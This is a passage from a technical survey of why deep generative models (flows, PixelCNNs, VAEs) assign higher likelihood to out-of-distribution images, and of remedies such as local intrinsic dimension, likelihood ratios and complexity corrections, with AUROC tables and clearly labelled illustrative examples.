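Bishop's rule would accept a vector of zeros as the most ordinary input possible for this exact model. The mid-grey image that Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow ranked first is a similar case, as are the images that Karczewski and colleagues steered towards high density. With a CIFAR-10 model, those steered images had higher density than all 512 ordinary samples at each noise level.

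The region that holds nearly all the probability is called the typical set. One proposed remedy is to reject inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. This is easier for the Gaussian, whose samples all have nearly the same log-density, than for photographs, whose log-densities vary widely. Guth and colleagues computed the densities of 50,000 ImageNet test images, reduced to 64 × 64 grey pixels, and found that the highest was about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the lowest. For 50,000 samples from a standard Gaussian with the same number of dimensions, the ratio would almost certainly be below 10²⁰⁰.

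Images with small objects on blank backgrounds had the highest densities, and images full of texture had the lowest. These values do not seem to be an accident of training, since two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave nearly identical results. An outlier's density can therefore be very high and still fall within the range for ordinary photographs.

A textured image has a lower density than a plain one, but there are vastly more possible textured images. These two differences almost cancel, so both kinds appear in the same test set.

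### Local intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues based an outlier detector on the difference between density and probability. Models give outliers high likelihood but never generate them, so the outliers must lie in regions of high density and very little volume. Such regions arise when the data vary in only a few directions. The number of directions in which data can vary around a point is called the local intrinsic dimension. For a circle drawn on a plane, it is 1, although the plane has two dimensions.

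Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. One is flat, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third. The other is a needle, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The needle is far from the flat component and has a small weight δ in the mixture, but the density at its centre is still higher than at the centre of the flat component whenever ε is less than about σδ.

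For example, with σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁷, the needle's centre is ten times as dense, but only one sample in a million comes from the needle. Dividing each component's probability by its density gives its effective volume, which is proportional to ε³(σ/ε)^k for local dimension k and is therefore smaller when k is lower.

This account still holds if the model is slightly wrong. If the real data came only from the flat component, the needle would be a mistake, but it would raise the divergence KL(P‖p) by only about 10⁻⁶ nats, which would be hardly detectable in training. The account also explains why inversions favour simple outliers. A model that gave high density to a region of higher dimension, and hence larger volume, would have to put substantial probability there and would generate those images. The account does not explain why the spurious peaks fall on house numbers in particular.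 For that, Kamkari and colleagues point to earlier findings about the local pixel patterns that convolutional flows learn.

Estimating the dimension at an image requires only the trained model. A flow's inverse maps latent vectors to images, and the singular values of its Jacobian measure how far the image moves in each direction when the latent vector changes. The estimate is the number of singular values above a cut-off. For a diffusion model, the method adds a little noise to the image many times and collects the directions in which the network would move the noisy copies. These directions are roughly perpendicular to the low-dimensional region, so the estimate is the total number of dimensions minus the number of independent directions collected. The cut-off is set by matching a standard estimate of dimension on the training data, so no outliers are needed.

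The detector uses two thresholds:

- if log p(x) is below the first threshold, reject x;
- if log p(x) is above it but the local dimension is below the second threshold, also reject x;
- if both are high, accept x.

Plain likelihood differs only in the middle case, where it would accept the input. The table compares the two methods' AUROCs using the same trained models.

| Trained on | Outliers | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two thresholds |
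|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The severe inversions disappear, and the pairs that likelihood already handled well get no worse. This is partly because of how Kamkari and colleagues calculate the AUROC. Many combinations of the two thresholds give the same false-alarm rate, and they count only the best combination at each rate. Turning off the second threshold recovers plain likelihood, so the combined AUROC can never be lower than likelihood's. A user who has to fix both thresholds before seeing any outliers should expect somewhat worse results. But the calculation alone could hardly raise an AUROC from 0.06 to 0.94, so the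 dimension must also help to identify outliers.

Faces remain hard to separate from CIFAR-10, with a score of about 0.65. A normalised autoencoder, an energy-based model designed to detect outliers, reached 0.887 on that pair.

In Guth and colleagues' ImageNet model, images with higher density had neighbourhoods of lower dimension, which independently supports the link between density and dimension. But the dimension also depended heavily on the size of the neighbourhood, and at many sizes some images had nearly full-dimensional neighbourhoods while others had neighbourhoods of very low dimension. It may therefore be too simple to say that each image lies on a surface of one definite dimension, even if the estimates are useful for ranking.

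### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh's objection applies even to a perfect density with no spurious peaks. A density depends on how one chooses to describe the object, and a different description can reverse the ranking. By the change-of-variables formula, an invertible new description z = f(x) in one dimension has density

p_z(f(x)) = p_x(x) / |f′(x)|

Suppose a workshop makes square tiles with sides of up to 1 metre, and the side length x has density 1.5√x. A tile with a side of 0.25 has density 0.75 and a tile with a side of 1 has density 1.5, so the small tile looks more unusual. If we describe each tile by its area, x², we must divide its density by the derivative, 2x. The two densities become 1.5 and 0.75, so the large tile now looks more unusual, although the tiles and their probabilities have not changed. If we instead describe each tile by x^1.5, the share of tiles no larger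 than it, every tile has density 1, so density cannot rank them.

Le Lan and Dinh take it as a principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, an invertible change of coordinates should not turn an ordinary object into an outlier. They then prove that density violates this principle. For any strictly positive density on a convex space, and any continuous scores that stay above some positive minimum, an invertible change that alters only one coordinate can make the new density at each point equal that point's score.

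Requiring a particular overall distribution does not solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, one can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even if a flow's latent vectors follow a standard normal distribution, those near the origin may not be ordinary.

The entropy explanation also depends on the choice of coordinates. Changing coordinates leaves both divergences in the identity unchanged but shifts H(P) and H(Q) by different amounts, so "simpler than the training data" only means simpler in the chosen coordinates.

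One objection is that images have a standard description, their raw pixels, and nobody would distort the coordinates to mislead a detector. Stored pixels take only 256 values, so each image has a probability rather than a density, and renaming the images cannot change it. Nalisnick and colleagues' PixelCNN worked with such probabilities and still ranked SVHN above CIFAR-10, so that inversion cannot be an artefact of continuous coordinates.

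Le Lan and Dinh accept that their proof does not carry over directly to discrete data, but they regard the pixel grid as an arbitrary choice. Manufacturers tune cameras for particular purposes, and the makers of CIFAR-10 shrank its photographs to 32 × 32 pixels. Choosing which inputs to treat as identical also changes discrete probabilities.

Their own example uses raw pixel colours. Most pixels are shades of black, spread over a cube of colours ten brightness levels wide in each channel. About one pixel in a thousand is white, but the white pixels occupy a cube only one level wide, with a thousandth of the volume. The white pixels therefore have the same density as the black ones, even though they stand out to any viewer.

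A Gaussian example from Li and colleagues also shows that a more accurate density does not necessarily detect outliers better. They began with a model that gave in-distribution data high likelihood and moved its covariance matrix step by step towards the identity matrix. The model became less accurate, but it got better at detecting outliers throughout.

Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a detector needs an explicit assumption about what outliers look like. Bishop's rule already assumes that outliers have a constant density. A constant density over pixel values would make nearly all outliers look like random noise, but images of house numbers don't look like that.

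## What trained networks get wrong about images

An exact density can be higher for outliers than for typical data, but the true density of CIFAR-10 photographs may not behave this way. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the true density at an image of a house number is zero. If they are right, every model that assigns house numbers higher density than the photographs has misestimated the density, and Bishop's rule needs a better model rather than a different score.

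### The case for estimation error

Their target is the typical-set account, which Nalisnick and colleagues developed in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). On that account, house numbers may lie where the density is high but the total probability is negligible. The argument against it has four steps:

1. If house numbers have high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, the two distributions must overlap.
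2. Overlap has implausible consequences. No detector could separate the two sets perfectly, and a wrong model could outperform an exact one.
3. It is more reasonable to assume no overlap, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples.
4. Without overlap, the exact density at every house number is zero, so a model that assigns a high density there has misestimated it.

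The last step is valid. It also avoids Le Lan and Dinh's objection about coordinates, because a change of coordinates can reorder positive densities but cannot make a zero density positive.

The second step is the weakest because the proof that overlap rules out perfect detection does not establish how often errors occur. Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 20 apart overlap everywhere, yet a threshold halfway between them misclassifies fewer than one input in 10²³.

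Lily Zhang and colleagues found a case where an inexact model detected outliers better than the exact one. They treated a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted new samples worse than the first, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but separated them from CelebA faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. This is possible because the best outlier score is the ratio of the normal data's density to the outliers' density, and an error in a model's density can happen to move it closer to that ratio.

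They also call the typical set arbitrary. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in four and we toss it many times. The single most probable sequence is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75% heads. If we swap one of those for the all-heads sequence, the new set is the same size and slightly more probable. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore cannot justify rejecting the all-heads sequence. This is a good objection to typicality as a remedy, but it does not show that the true density is low for images of house numbers.

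The remaining step is the third, which Lily Zhang and colleagues themselves call "untestable". The argument requires only that the exact density be far lower at house numbers than at photographs, not that there be zero overlap.

Such an error can survive training because it involves very little probability, like the needle in the example from Kamkari and colleagues. In an example from Lily Zhang and colleagues, the training distribution is uniform over a million possible images and the outliers are uniform over 10,000 others. A model that moves 1% of its probability to the outliers gives each one a probability of 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ left for each training image. This raises its average negative log-likelihood on training images, originally 13.8155 nats, by only about 0.01 nats. With 100 possible outliers, moving 0.01% is enough to make each outlier more likely than a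 training image, and the increase is about 0.0001 nats.

A defender of the entropy account can accept this example because it depends on entropy. The entropy of a uniform distribution is the logarithm of its size, so the outliers have 4.6 nats less entropy than the training images. If we swapped the two sizes, the model would have to misplace more than 99% of its probability to produce an inversion. The identity that relates average likelihood to entropy and divergence holds even when the model is wrong, so estimation error can invert the averages only when the outliers have low enough entropy.

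If outliers had 0.5 bits per dimension less entropy than the training distribution, a model of 32 × 32 colour images could give them higher likelihoods than in-distribution images by misplacing about 10⁻⁴⁶² of its probability, an error too small for any test set to detect.

### How a coupling layer predicts pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked to the architecture of flows to explain why outliers such as house numbers receive the misplaced probability. They first proved that, for any bounded density and any finite set of outliers, another density matches it on every training image but is arbitrarily high on the outliers. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so something other than the training objective must determine which one training finds.

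In RealNVP's coupling layers, the half of the pixel values that a layer changes is hidden from the layer's network, often in a checkerboard pattern. The layer applies the shift t before the scale exp(s), so a hidden value a becomes

a′ = (a + t) · exp(s)

Training favours large scales, but a large scale also magnifies whatever remains after the shift, and the Gaussian density on the latent vector penalises large values. A large scale therefore increases the likelihood only where −t is close to a, that is, where the network has predicted the hidden pixel accurately.

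Suppose pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the predictions are typically wrong by 0.1. The best scale is about 10, which turns a typical error into a latent value of 1. If the typical error falls to 0.01, the scale can rise to 100 while the typical latent value stays at 1. This increases the log-likelihood by log 10, or 3.3 bits, for that pixel value.

A hidden pixel in a checkerboard has visible neighbours on every side, and their average is often a good prediction whatever the picture shows. A network that learns this from photographs of animals can apply it to house numbers, where it works even better because the images are smoother. Kirichenko and colleagues found the largest scales in backgrounds and other patches of uniform colour. RealNVP and Glow also hide whole channels, but they first move neighbouring pixels into different channels, so the task is much the same.

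Their pictures of the intermediate layers support this explanation. When they gave a celebrity's face to a RealNVP trained on ImageNet, the shifts in the first layers reproduced the face about as closely as they did ImageNet photographs. In a RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST, the edges of a handwritten digit were still recognisable in the latent vector, so the flow had encoded the image's visual layout rather than the kind of object in it.

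Besides using neighbouring pixels, a flow can also predict hidden pixels from information that earlier layers have stored in the visible ones. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a three-layer flow on FashionMNIST in which each layer hid either the top or the bottom half of the image. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly. The second then reconstructed the top half almost perfectly, even for handwritten digits, which a network trained on clothes could not have predicted from the bottom half alone. In this process, which they call co-adaptation, the first layer had stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it.

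### Changing the masks and the networks

If these shortcuts cause the inversion, blocking them should weaken it. With standard designs, RealNVP's AUROC was 0.108 for FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.063 for CelebA against SVHN. Kirichenko and colleagues then tried changing the masks and adding a bottleneck. The mask changes included a cycle in which each layer updates one quarter of the image from the previous quarter, so information must pass through the other quarters before it returns. The bottleneck limits the signal inside each layer's network to a small number of values. They report the results as histograms, without AUROCs.

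| Version of RealNVP | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CelebA against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | MNIST higher | SVHN higher |
| Top and bottom halves | MNIST higher on average, but better ranking | SVHN higher on average, but better ranking |
| Cycle of four quarters | FashionMNIST higher on average | SVHN slightly higher |
| Narrowest bottleneck (10 values for FashionMNIST, 30 for CelebA) | FashionMNIST much higher | SVHN slightly higher |

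On FashionMNIST, bottlenecks of 50 and 100 values also corrected the ranking, although the likelihoods of the two datasets overlapped more at 100. The changes removed the inversion on grey images but only reduced it on colour ones.

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) replaced Glow's convolutional networks, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, with fully connected ones. The AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81, while the fit to FashionMNIST worsened from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension. Because detection improved as the density model got much worse, this experiment cannot show that reducing estimation error removes the inversion.

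Coupling layers are also not the whole explanation, since PixelCNNs and VAEs have none. NeurIPS (2020) accepted the work by Kirichenko and colleagues and, in its meta-review, asked them to make clear from the start that they studied one specific type of flow.

A much simpler model also tends to assign higher likelihood to outliers than to images like those it was trained on. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted a single multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 and obtained an AUROC of 0.02 against SVHN. This model contains only the mean image and the covariances between pairs of pixel values. It has no masks or convolutions, so the common factor is more likely to be the smoothness of images than any one network design.

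### Where the bits go

Experiments by Schirrmeister and colleagues show how strongly local detail affects likelihood. They trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a broad collection of small photographs. The models ranked images by likelihood almost identically, with Spearman correlations above 0.96 (1 means two rankings agree completely). Rankings from small Glows trained only on 8 × 8 patches correlated with those from the full models at above 0.95.

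Another experiment combined pairs of images by taking the strength of each spatial frequency from one and the alignment of the frequencies (the phase) from the other. People mostly recognise the objects from the image that supplied the phase. But the likelihoods of the combined images correlated above 0.8 with those of the images that supplied the strengths, and below 0.05 with those of the images that supplied the phase.

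Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, measured the contribution of local detail more directly. They trained one ordinary PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 and another that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows and three columns away. Samples from the local model have plausible textures but no recognisable objects. The table gives bits per dimension.

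| Test images | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |

Everything the full model learned beyond that small window shortens its encoding of CIFAR-10 by 0.13 bits per dimension, or about 400 bits out of 10,000 per image. The local model assigns house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images by about 3,440 bits per image, and the full model still does so by about 3,040.

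The budget below is illustrative. The totals come from the full model's scores, but the division into parts is invented.

| Bits needed to describe | CIFAR-10 photograph | House number |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | 3 | 60 |
| Pose, position, lighting and main colours | 100 | 100 |
| Texture, edges and noise | 9,482 | 6,383 |
| Total | 9,585 | 6,543 |

Choosing among ten equally common classes takes 3.3 bits. The 60 bits for a house number correspond to a probability of about one in 10¹⁸ for this kind of object, yet the house number still scores 3,042 bits better overall. That probability would have to be about one in 10⁹³⁴ to cancel the advantage.

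Training barely rewards a model for learning such a tiny probability. If a model assigned a thousandth of its probability to house numbers, moving that probability to photographs would improve its score on them by only 0.0014 bits per image. Predicting texture slightly better would improve the score far more.

Likelihood barely separates outliers from training data when the two have similar textures. Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and took outliers from CIFAR-100, excluding vehicles and all animals except insects. Both sets come from the same larger collection of photographs. PixelCNN++ reached an AUROC of 0.49, about the same as guessing.

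Local detail also accounts for the reversal that Kim and Yoon produced by adding faint noise to SVHN. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) obtained the same reversal in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*. The noise raised SVHN's pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, so the variance explanation of Nalisnick and colleagues predicts no reversal. (The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but these figures fit a standard deviation of 0.0064, which is less than two brightness levels.)

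### Telling the explanations apart

Held-out likelihood cannot show whether the high density that models assign to outliers is correct, because the outliers lie in a region with too little probability to affect the measurement. Lily Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ to lower the likelihood of chosen outliers and found no loss of likelihood on the training distribution. They take this as evidence that a model can be equally good without assigning outliers higher likelihood. But one would expect the same result if the true density were high in that region and the region's volume were negligible.

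Guth and colleagues trained two networks separately and found that their density estimates agreed closely. They caution that both networks could share a bias, so agreement alone does not show that the estimates are correct. Checking for a shared bias requires the true density, which is available only for synthetic data.

One way to test whether models rank outliers correctly is to train them on samples from a known density. Wang and colleagues did this with 80,000 images generated by a VAE. They made outliers by setting half of the VAE's hidden code to zero, which gave them higher density under the VAE than the ordinary samples. A PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model trained on the samples also gave the outliers higher likelihood, so in this case their ranking was correct. The energy-based model separated the two groups much less than the true density did, so its error was to understate the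 outliers' advantage.

The opposite test needs outliers whose true density is low. Lu and colleagues came close to this in 2026 by changing the training data. They retrained a model on only the 10% of CIFAR-10 training images that a trained model had given the lowest density. These were the most complex images, so simple images were now outside the training distribution. They also trained models on only the single lowest-density image. The table shows how well each model's ranking of CIFAR-10 test images agreed with the ranking after ordinary training. Paired figures come from different points in training.

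| Model | Most complex 10% | One complex image | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT, an autoregressive transformer | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Glow | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.84 | 0.48 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.02 |

The training images were selected to be complex, so an exact density for them would not favour the simple images that were left out. Glow, iGPT and PixelCNN++ all favoured the simple images, which is strong evidence that estimation error alone can produce an inversion. Glow already showed part of this ranking before training, whereas iGPT and PixelCNN++ acquired it during training. PixelCNN++ was the exception when trained on a single image, because its ranking then followed how closely images resembled the training image in colour and texture.

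These results do not show that the ordinary ranking of CIFAR-10 and SVHN is wrong, since a network's bias towards simple images could happen to match the true density of natural photographs. That density remains unknown, and neither experiment measured it.

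## Likelihood ratios and corrections for input complexity

Since local detail dominates an image's log-likelihood, several groups have tried to subtract the part that any natural image would earn and to rank inputs by what remains. If p is the model of the training data and r is a reference model that captures the common part, the score is

log p(x) − log r(x) = log [p(x) / r(x)]

and a low value suggests an outlier. The reference can be a model of corrupted training data, a file compressor, or the upper levels of the model itself, as *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) notes in a short survey of these methods.

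### What the subtraction removes

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain the appeal of the ratio with their entropy identity. The entropy of the outliers enters the average of log p and the average of log r in the same way, so it cancels. The same happens for the training data, which leaves

E_P[log p/r] − E_Q[log p/r] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + KL(P‖r) − KL(Q‖r)

where P is again the training distribution and Q the outlier distribution. A ratio also escapes Le Lan and Dinh's objection about coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

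But the last two terms depend on the reference. The ratio is safe on average if r fits the outliers at least as well as it fits the training data, and it can fail if r fits the outliers much worse. In the earlier example, the training data have variance 1, the outliers have variance 0.01 and the model is exact. With a normal reference of variance 0.1, the average score of the training data is 4.5 nats above that of the outliers, which removes the inversion. With a reference of variance 4, the outliers still score 0.4 nats higher on average. The reference must therefore give simple inputs the high density they would get from any reasonable model, and a broad reference does not always do so.

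By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ideal reference density r is the density of the outliers, so any choice of r is in effect a guess about what the outliers will look like.

### A background model trained on perturbed data

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assume that each input has a background part x_B, such as the black area around a shoe, and a semantic part x_S, such as the shoe. If the two parts are independent, then p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S), and the same holds for r. The log-ratio becomes

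log [p(x_B) / r(x_B)] + log [p(x_S) / r(x_S)]

If both models describe backgrounds equally well, the first term is close to zero and only the semantic term is left. That term should be high for training data if p has learned the semantic patterns and r has not.

Ren and colleagues trained r with the same architecture as p, but on damaged copies of the training data, so nobody had to label which pixels were background. They picked each position with a fixed probability, usually between 10% and 30% for images, and replaced its value with a random one. This destroys the detailed structure while preserving overall statistics. In some runs they also penalised large weights in r, which discourages memorisation.

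The likelihood from a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels in an image. MNIST digits are mostly black, so they received high likelihoods, and likelihood alone detected them as outliers with an AUROC of only 0.089. The likelihood ratio raised this to 0.994. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the outliers, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.931, slightly below the 0.946 of an ensemble of 20 classifiers, which needs class labels.

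These results depend on how much of each input Ren and colleagues replaced. They chose the amount using a second set of outliers, which for FashionMNIST was NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. Without the weight penalty, the AUROC on NotMNIST was 0.358 when they replaced 10% of the pixels and 0.795 when they replaced 30%.

They also tried choosing the settings without real outliers, substituting training images with 2% of their pixels replaced. On this basis they chose 10% damage and a strong weight penalty. The resulting detector reached 0.958 on MNIST, but the same settings had scored only 0.414 on NotMNIST. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, likewise report that methods trained on perturbed inputs fail for certain outlier datasets.

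Ren and colleagues developed the method for a more practical problem, identifying bacteria from fragments of DNA. They cite estimates that 60–80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that are still unknown. They trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to predict each DNA letter from the ones before it, using 250-letter fragments from ten genera discovered before 2011. The outliers were fragments of the same length from 60 genera discovered after 2016.

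Here the background statistic is GC-content, the percentage of letters that are G or C. It strongly affects the likelihood, but it varies between groups of bacteria for reasons largely unrelated to whether a genus is new. The likelihood ratio was much less sensitive to GC-content and raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755, compared with 0.695 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers. An AUROC of 0.755 is still modest, and the genera most closely related to the training genera tended to be hardest to detect.

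### A compressor as the reference

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, avoid training a second model. Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the size in bits of the image after lossless compression, in a format such as PNG or the newer FLIF. They divide both terms by the number of input values. A high S suggests an outlier.

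The score S(x) is also a likelihood ratio. A compressor that uses L(x) bits for an image implicitly gives it the probability r(x) = 2^(−L(x)). These values sum to at most 1 over all images for any compressor whose output can be decoded unambiguously. Substituting −log₂ r(x) for L(x) gives S(x) = −log₂ [p(x)/r(x)], which is the log-ratio with its sign reversed.

A compressor is a natural reference because file size predicts likelihood well. Across a dozen image sets, an image's PNG size had a correlation of −0.94 with its log-likelihood under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Serrà and colleagues also tried PNG size alone as an outlier score, counting larger files as more anomalous. This score's AUROC for SVHN was 0.077, almost the same as Glow's 0.083.

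The example below compares a smooth image of a house number with a textured photograph of a dog under a model trained on photographs of animals. The figures are invented but close to the averages that Mingtian Zhang and colleagues measured for SVHN and CIFAR-10 with a PixelCNN and with FLIF.

| Bits per image | House number (smooth) | Dog (textured) |
|---|---|---|
| Needed by the model, −log₂ p(x) | 6,500 | 9,600 |
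| Needed by the compressor, L(x) | 9,000 | 12,900 |
| Difference, S(x) | −2,500 | −3,300 |

The model gives the house number a log-likelihood 3,100 bits higher than the dog's, but the compressor also encodes the house number in fewer bits. The model saves 3,300 bits over the compressor on the dog and only 2,500 on the house number, so S correctly ranks the house number as more anomalous, by 800 bits.

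Serrà and colleagues mention S > 0 as a possible threshold for rejecting an input, since the compressor then encodes the input in fewer bits than the model does. In this example neither image scores above zero, so both would be accepted, because a good image model encodes even outliers in fewer bits than a general-purpose compressor does. The threshold has to be set from the scores of training data.

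In this example, the model uses 28% fewer bits than the compressor on the house number and 26% fewer on the dog. The dog scores as more normal only because its larger file has more bits to save. If a model's advantage over a compressor generally grows with file size, subtracting the file size overcorrects, and complex images will look more normal than they should.

With FLIF and a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 for SVHN, from 0.621 to 0.863 for CelebA, from 0.609 to 0.931 for traffic signs and from 0.582 to 0.736 for CIFAR-100. These figures are somewhat too high because Serrà and colleagues compared the outliers with Glow's training images. CIFAR-10's test images, compared in the same way, had an AUROC of 0.618 when it should have been 0.5. Schirrmeister and colleagues compared outliers with test images instead, using PNG rather than FLIF, and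 obtained 0.754 for SVHN and 0.573 for CIFAR-100.

Performance also depends on the compressor. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST with MNIST as the outliers, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

### Learned references

Schirrmeister and colleagues used a Glow trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of small photographs, as the reference. They started the main model from the reference's weights and trained it further on the narrower dataset. The table compares this reference with two others. The main model is always a Glow, and the results are from before any training on auxiliary outliers. LSUN is a set of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms.

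| Trained on | Outliers | No reference | PNG | Glow on broad data | PixelCNN++ on broad data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the last column, the main model and the reference have different architectures. PixelCNN++ assigns much higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs than Glow does, but the gap is smaller for SVHN house numbers. Subtracting the PixelCNN++ log-likelihood therefore lowers the photographs' scores most, and the inversion returns. With PixelCNN++ as both the main model and the reference, the AUROC for SVHN was 0.944.

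CIFAR-100 remains difficult even with the best reference, since removing common texture does little to separate two sets whose textures are already alike.

Mingtian Zhang and colleagues need no extra data. Their reference is the local model described earlier, which predicts each pixel from a small window of preceding pixels. They treat the full PixelCNN as a product of two factors, p(x) ∝ p_local(x) · p_nonlocal(x). Dividing by the local model then leaves an unnormalised density for the structure beyond the window. They object that Ren and colleagues' split into background and semantic parts does not suit every image and that random damage is not justified on principle.

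With a local model whose window reaches three pixels, the likelihood ratio between the full and local models achieved an AUROC of 1.000 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, 0.969 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.949 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. Likelihood alone scored 0.602 on the last pair. The full model's advantage over the local one falls from about 400 bits per image on CIFAR-10 to about 60 on CelebA.

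The method stops working if the window is too large, because the local model then becomes the full model and the ratio is 1 for every image. On FashionMNIST, the full model's advantage over the local one fell from 0.39 bits per dimension with a window of one pixel to 0.10 with a window of five. The evaluation excluded CIFAR-100 because it shares classes with CIFAR-10, so the results do not show how well the ratio separates photographs with similar textures.

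*Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, 2021) takes the reference for its likelihood ratio from the model itself. A hierarchical VAE has several layers of latent variables. The lower layers mostly encode edges and texture, while the upper layers encode more of what the image shows. The lower layers have far more dimensions, so they dominate the usual likelihood bound.

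Havtorn and colleagues compute the bound twice. The first bound, L, uses the encoder for every layer. The second, L^{>k}, uses the encoder only for the layers above layer k, and the model fills in the lower layers with what it would normally expect given the upper ones. The score is

L − L^{>k} = KL(q_k‖p(z|x)) − KL(q‖p(z|x))

where p(z|x) is the true distribution of codes for the image, q is the encoder's approximation and q_k is the version with the lower layers filled in. Each bound equals log p(x) minus its own divergence, so log p(x) cancels exactly. An outlier should get a high score because the upper layers alone lead the model to reconstruct something closer to its training data. In their pictures, a VAE trained on FashionMNIST copied handwritten digits well when it used every layer, but the copies looked more and more like clothes as it relied on higher layers.

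Rare details in ordinary images may cause false alarms. In a model trained on celebrities' faces, reconstructions from higher layers first turned a pair of sunglasses into ordinary glasses and then removed them. The model would therefore reconstruct a genuine face with sunglasses less accurately in the second bound, and the face would tend to get a higher outlier score.

### Refitting the model to one input

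In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit compare a VAE with a copy refitted to the single image being tested. They keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder by gradient steps until the likelihood bound for that image stops rising. The regret is the resulting increase in log-likelihood. An image like the training data should gain little, because training has already fitted the encoder to such images, whereas an outlier should gain more.

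Regret raised the AUROC from 0.201 to 0.988 for FashionMNIST against MNIST and from 0.193 to 0.875 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Its AUROC was lower for photographs with textures like CIFAR-10's, at 0.714 for CelebA and 0.691 for LSUN. The extra computation took less than 0.3 seconds per image.

The decoder has to stay fixed. When Xiao and colleagues also refitted the decoder, the AUROC fell to 0.195 for SVHN and 0.002 for random noise. A decoder can learn to reproduce any single image, so the gain no longer depends on whether the image was familiar. If only the encoder changes, every image still has to pass through the narrow hidden code.

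Likelihood regret was developed because the earlier corrections often fail with VAEs. On a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio detected SVHN with an AUROC of only 0.265. The PNG-based complexity correction reached 0.912 on SVHN, better than regret, but only 0.032 on random noise, which plain likelihood detected perfectly.

A VAE's likelihoods differ less between datasets than other models' likelihoods do. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN was 0.49 bits per dimension for the VAE and 1.40 for Glow. Noise compresses poorly, so subtracting its large compressed size outweighs the VAE's small likelihood gap and makes the noise look ordinary.

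### Outliers more complex than the training data

Corrections for complexity help when the outliers are simpler than the training data. Kim and Yoon also tested more complex outliers. To train their background models, they perturbed pixels in the images with a probability of 0.2. They used PNG as the compressor. The table shows AUROCs.

| Trained on | Outliers | Flow | Likelihood | PNG correction | Background ratio |
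|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Glow | 0.081 | 0.872 | 0.848 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Residual flow | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.851 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Glow | 0.992 | 0.527 | 0.108 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Residual flow | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.964 |
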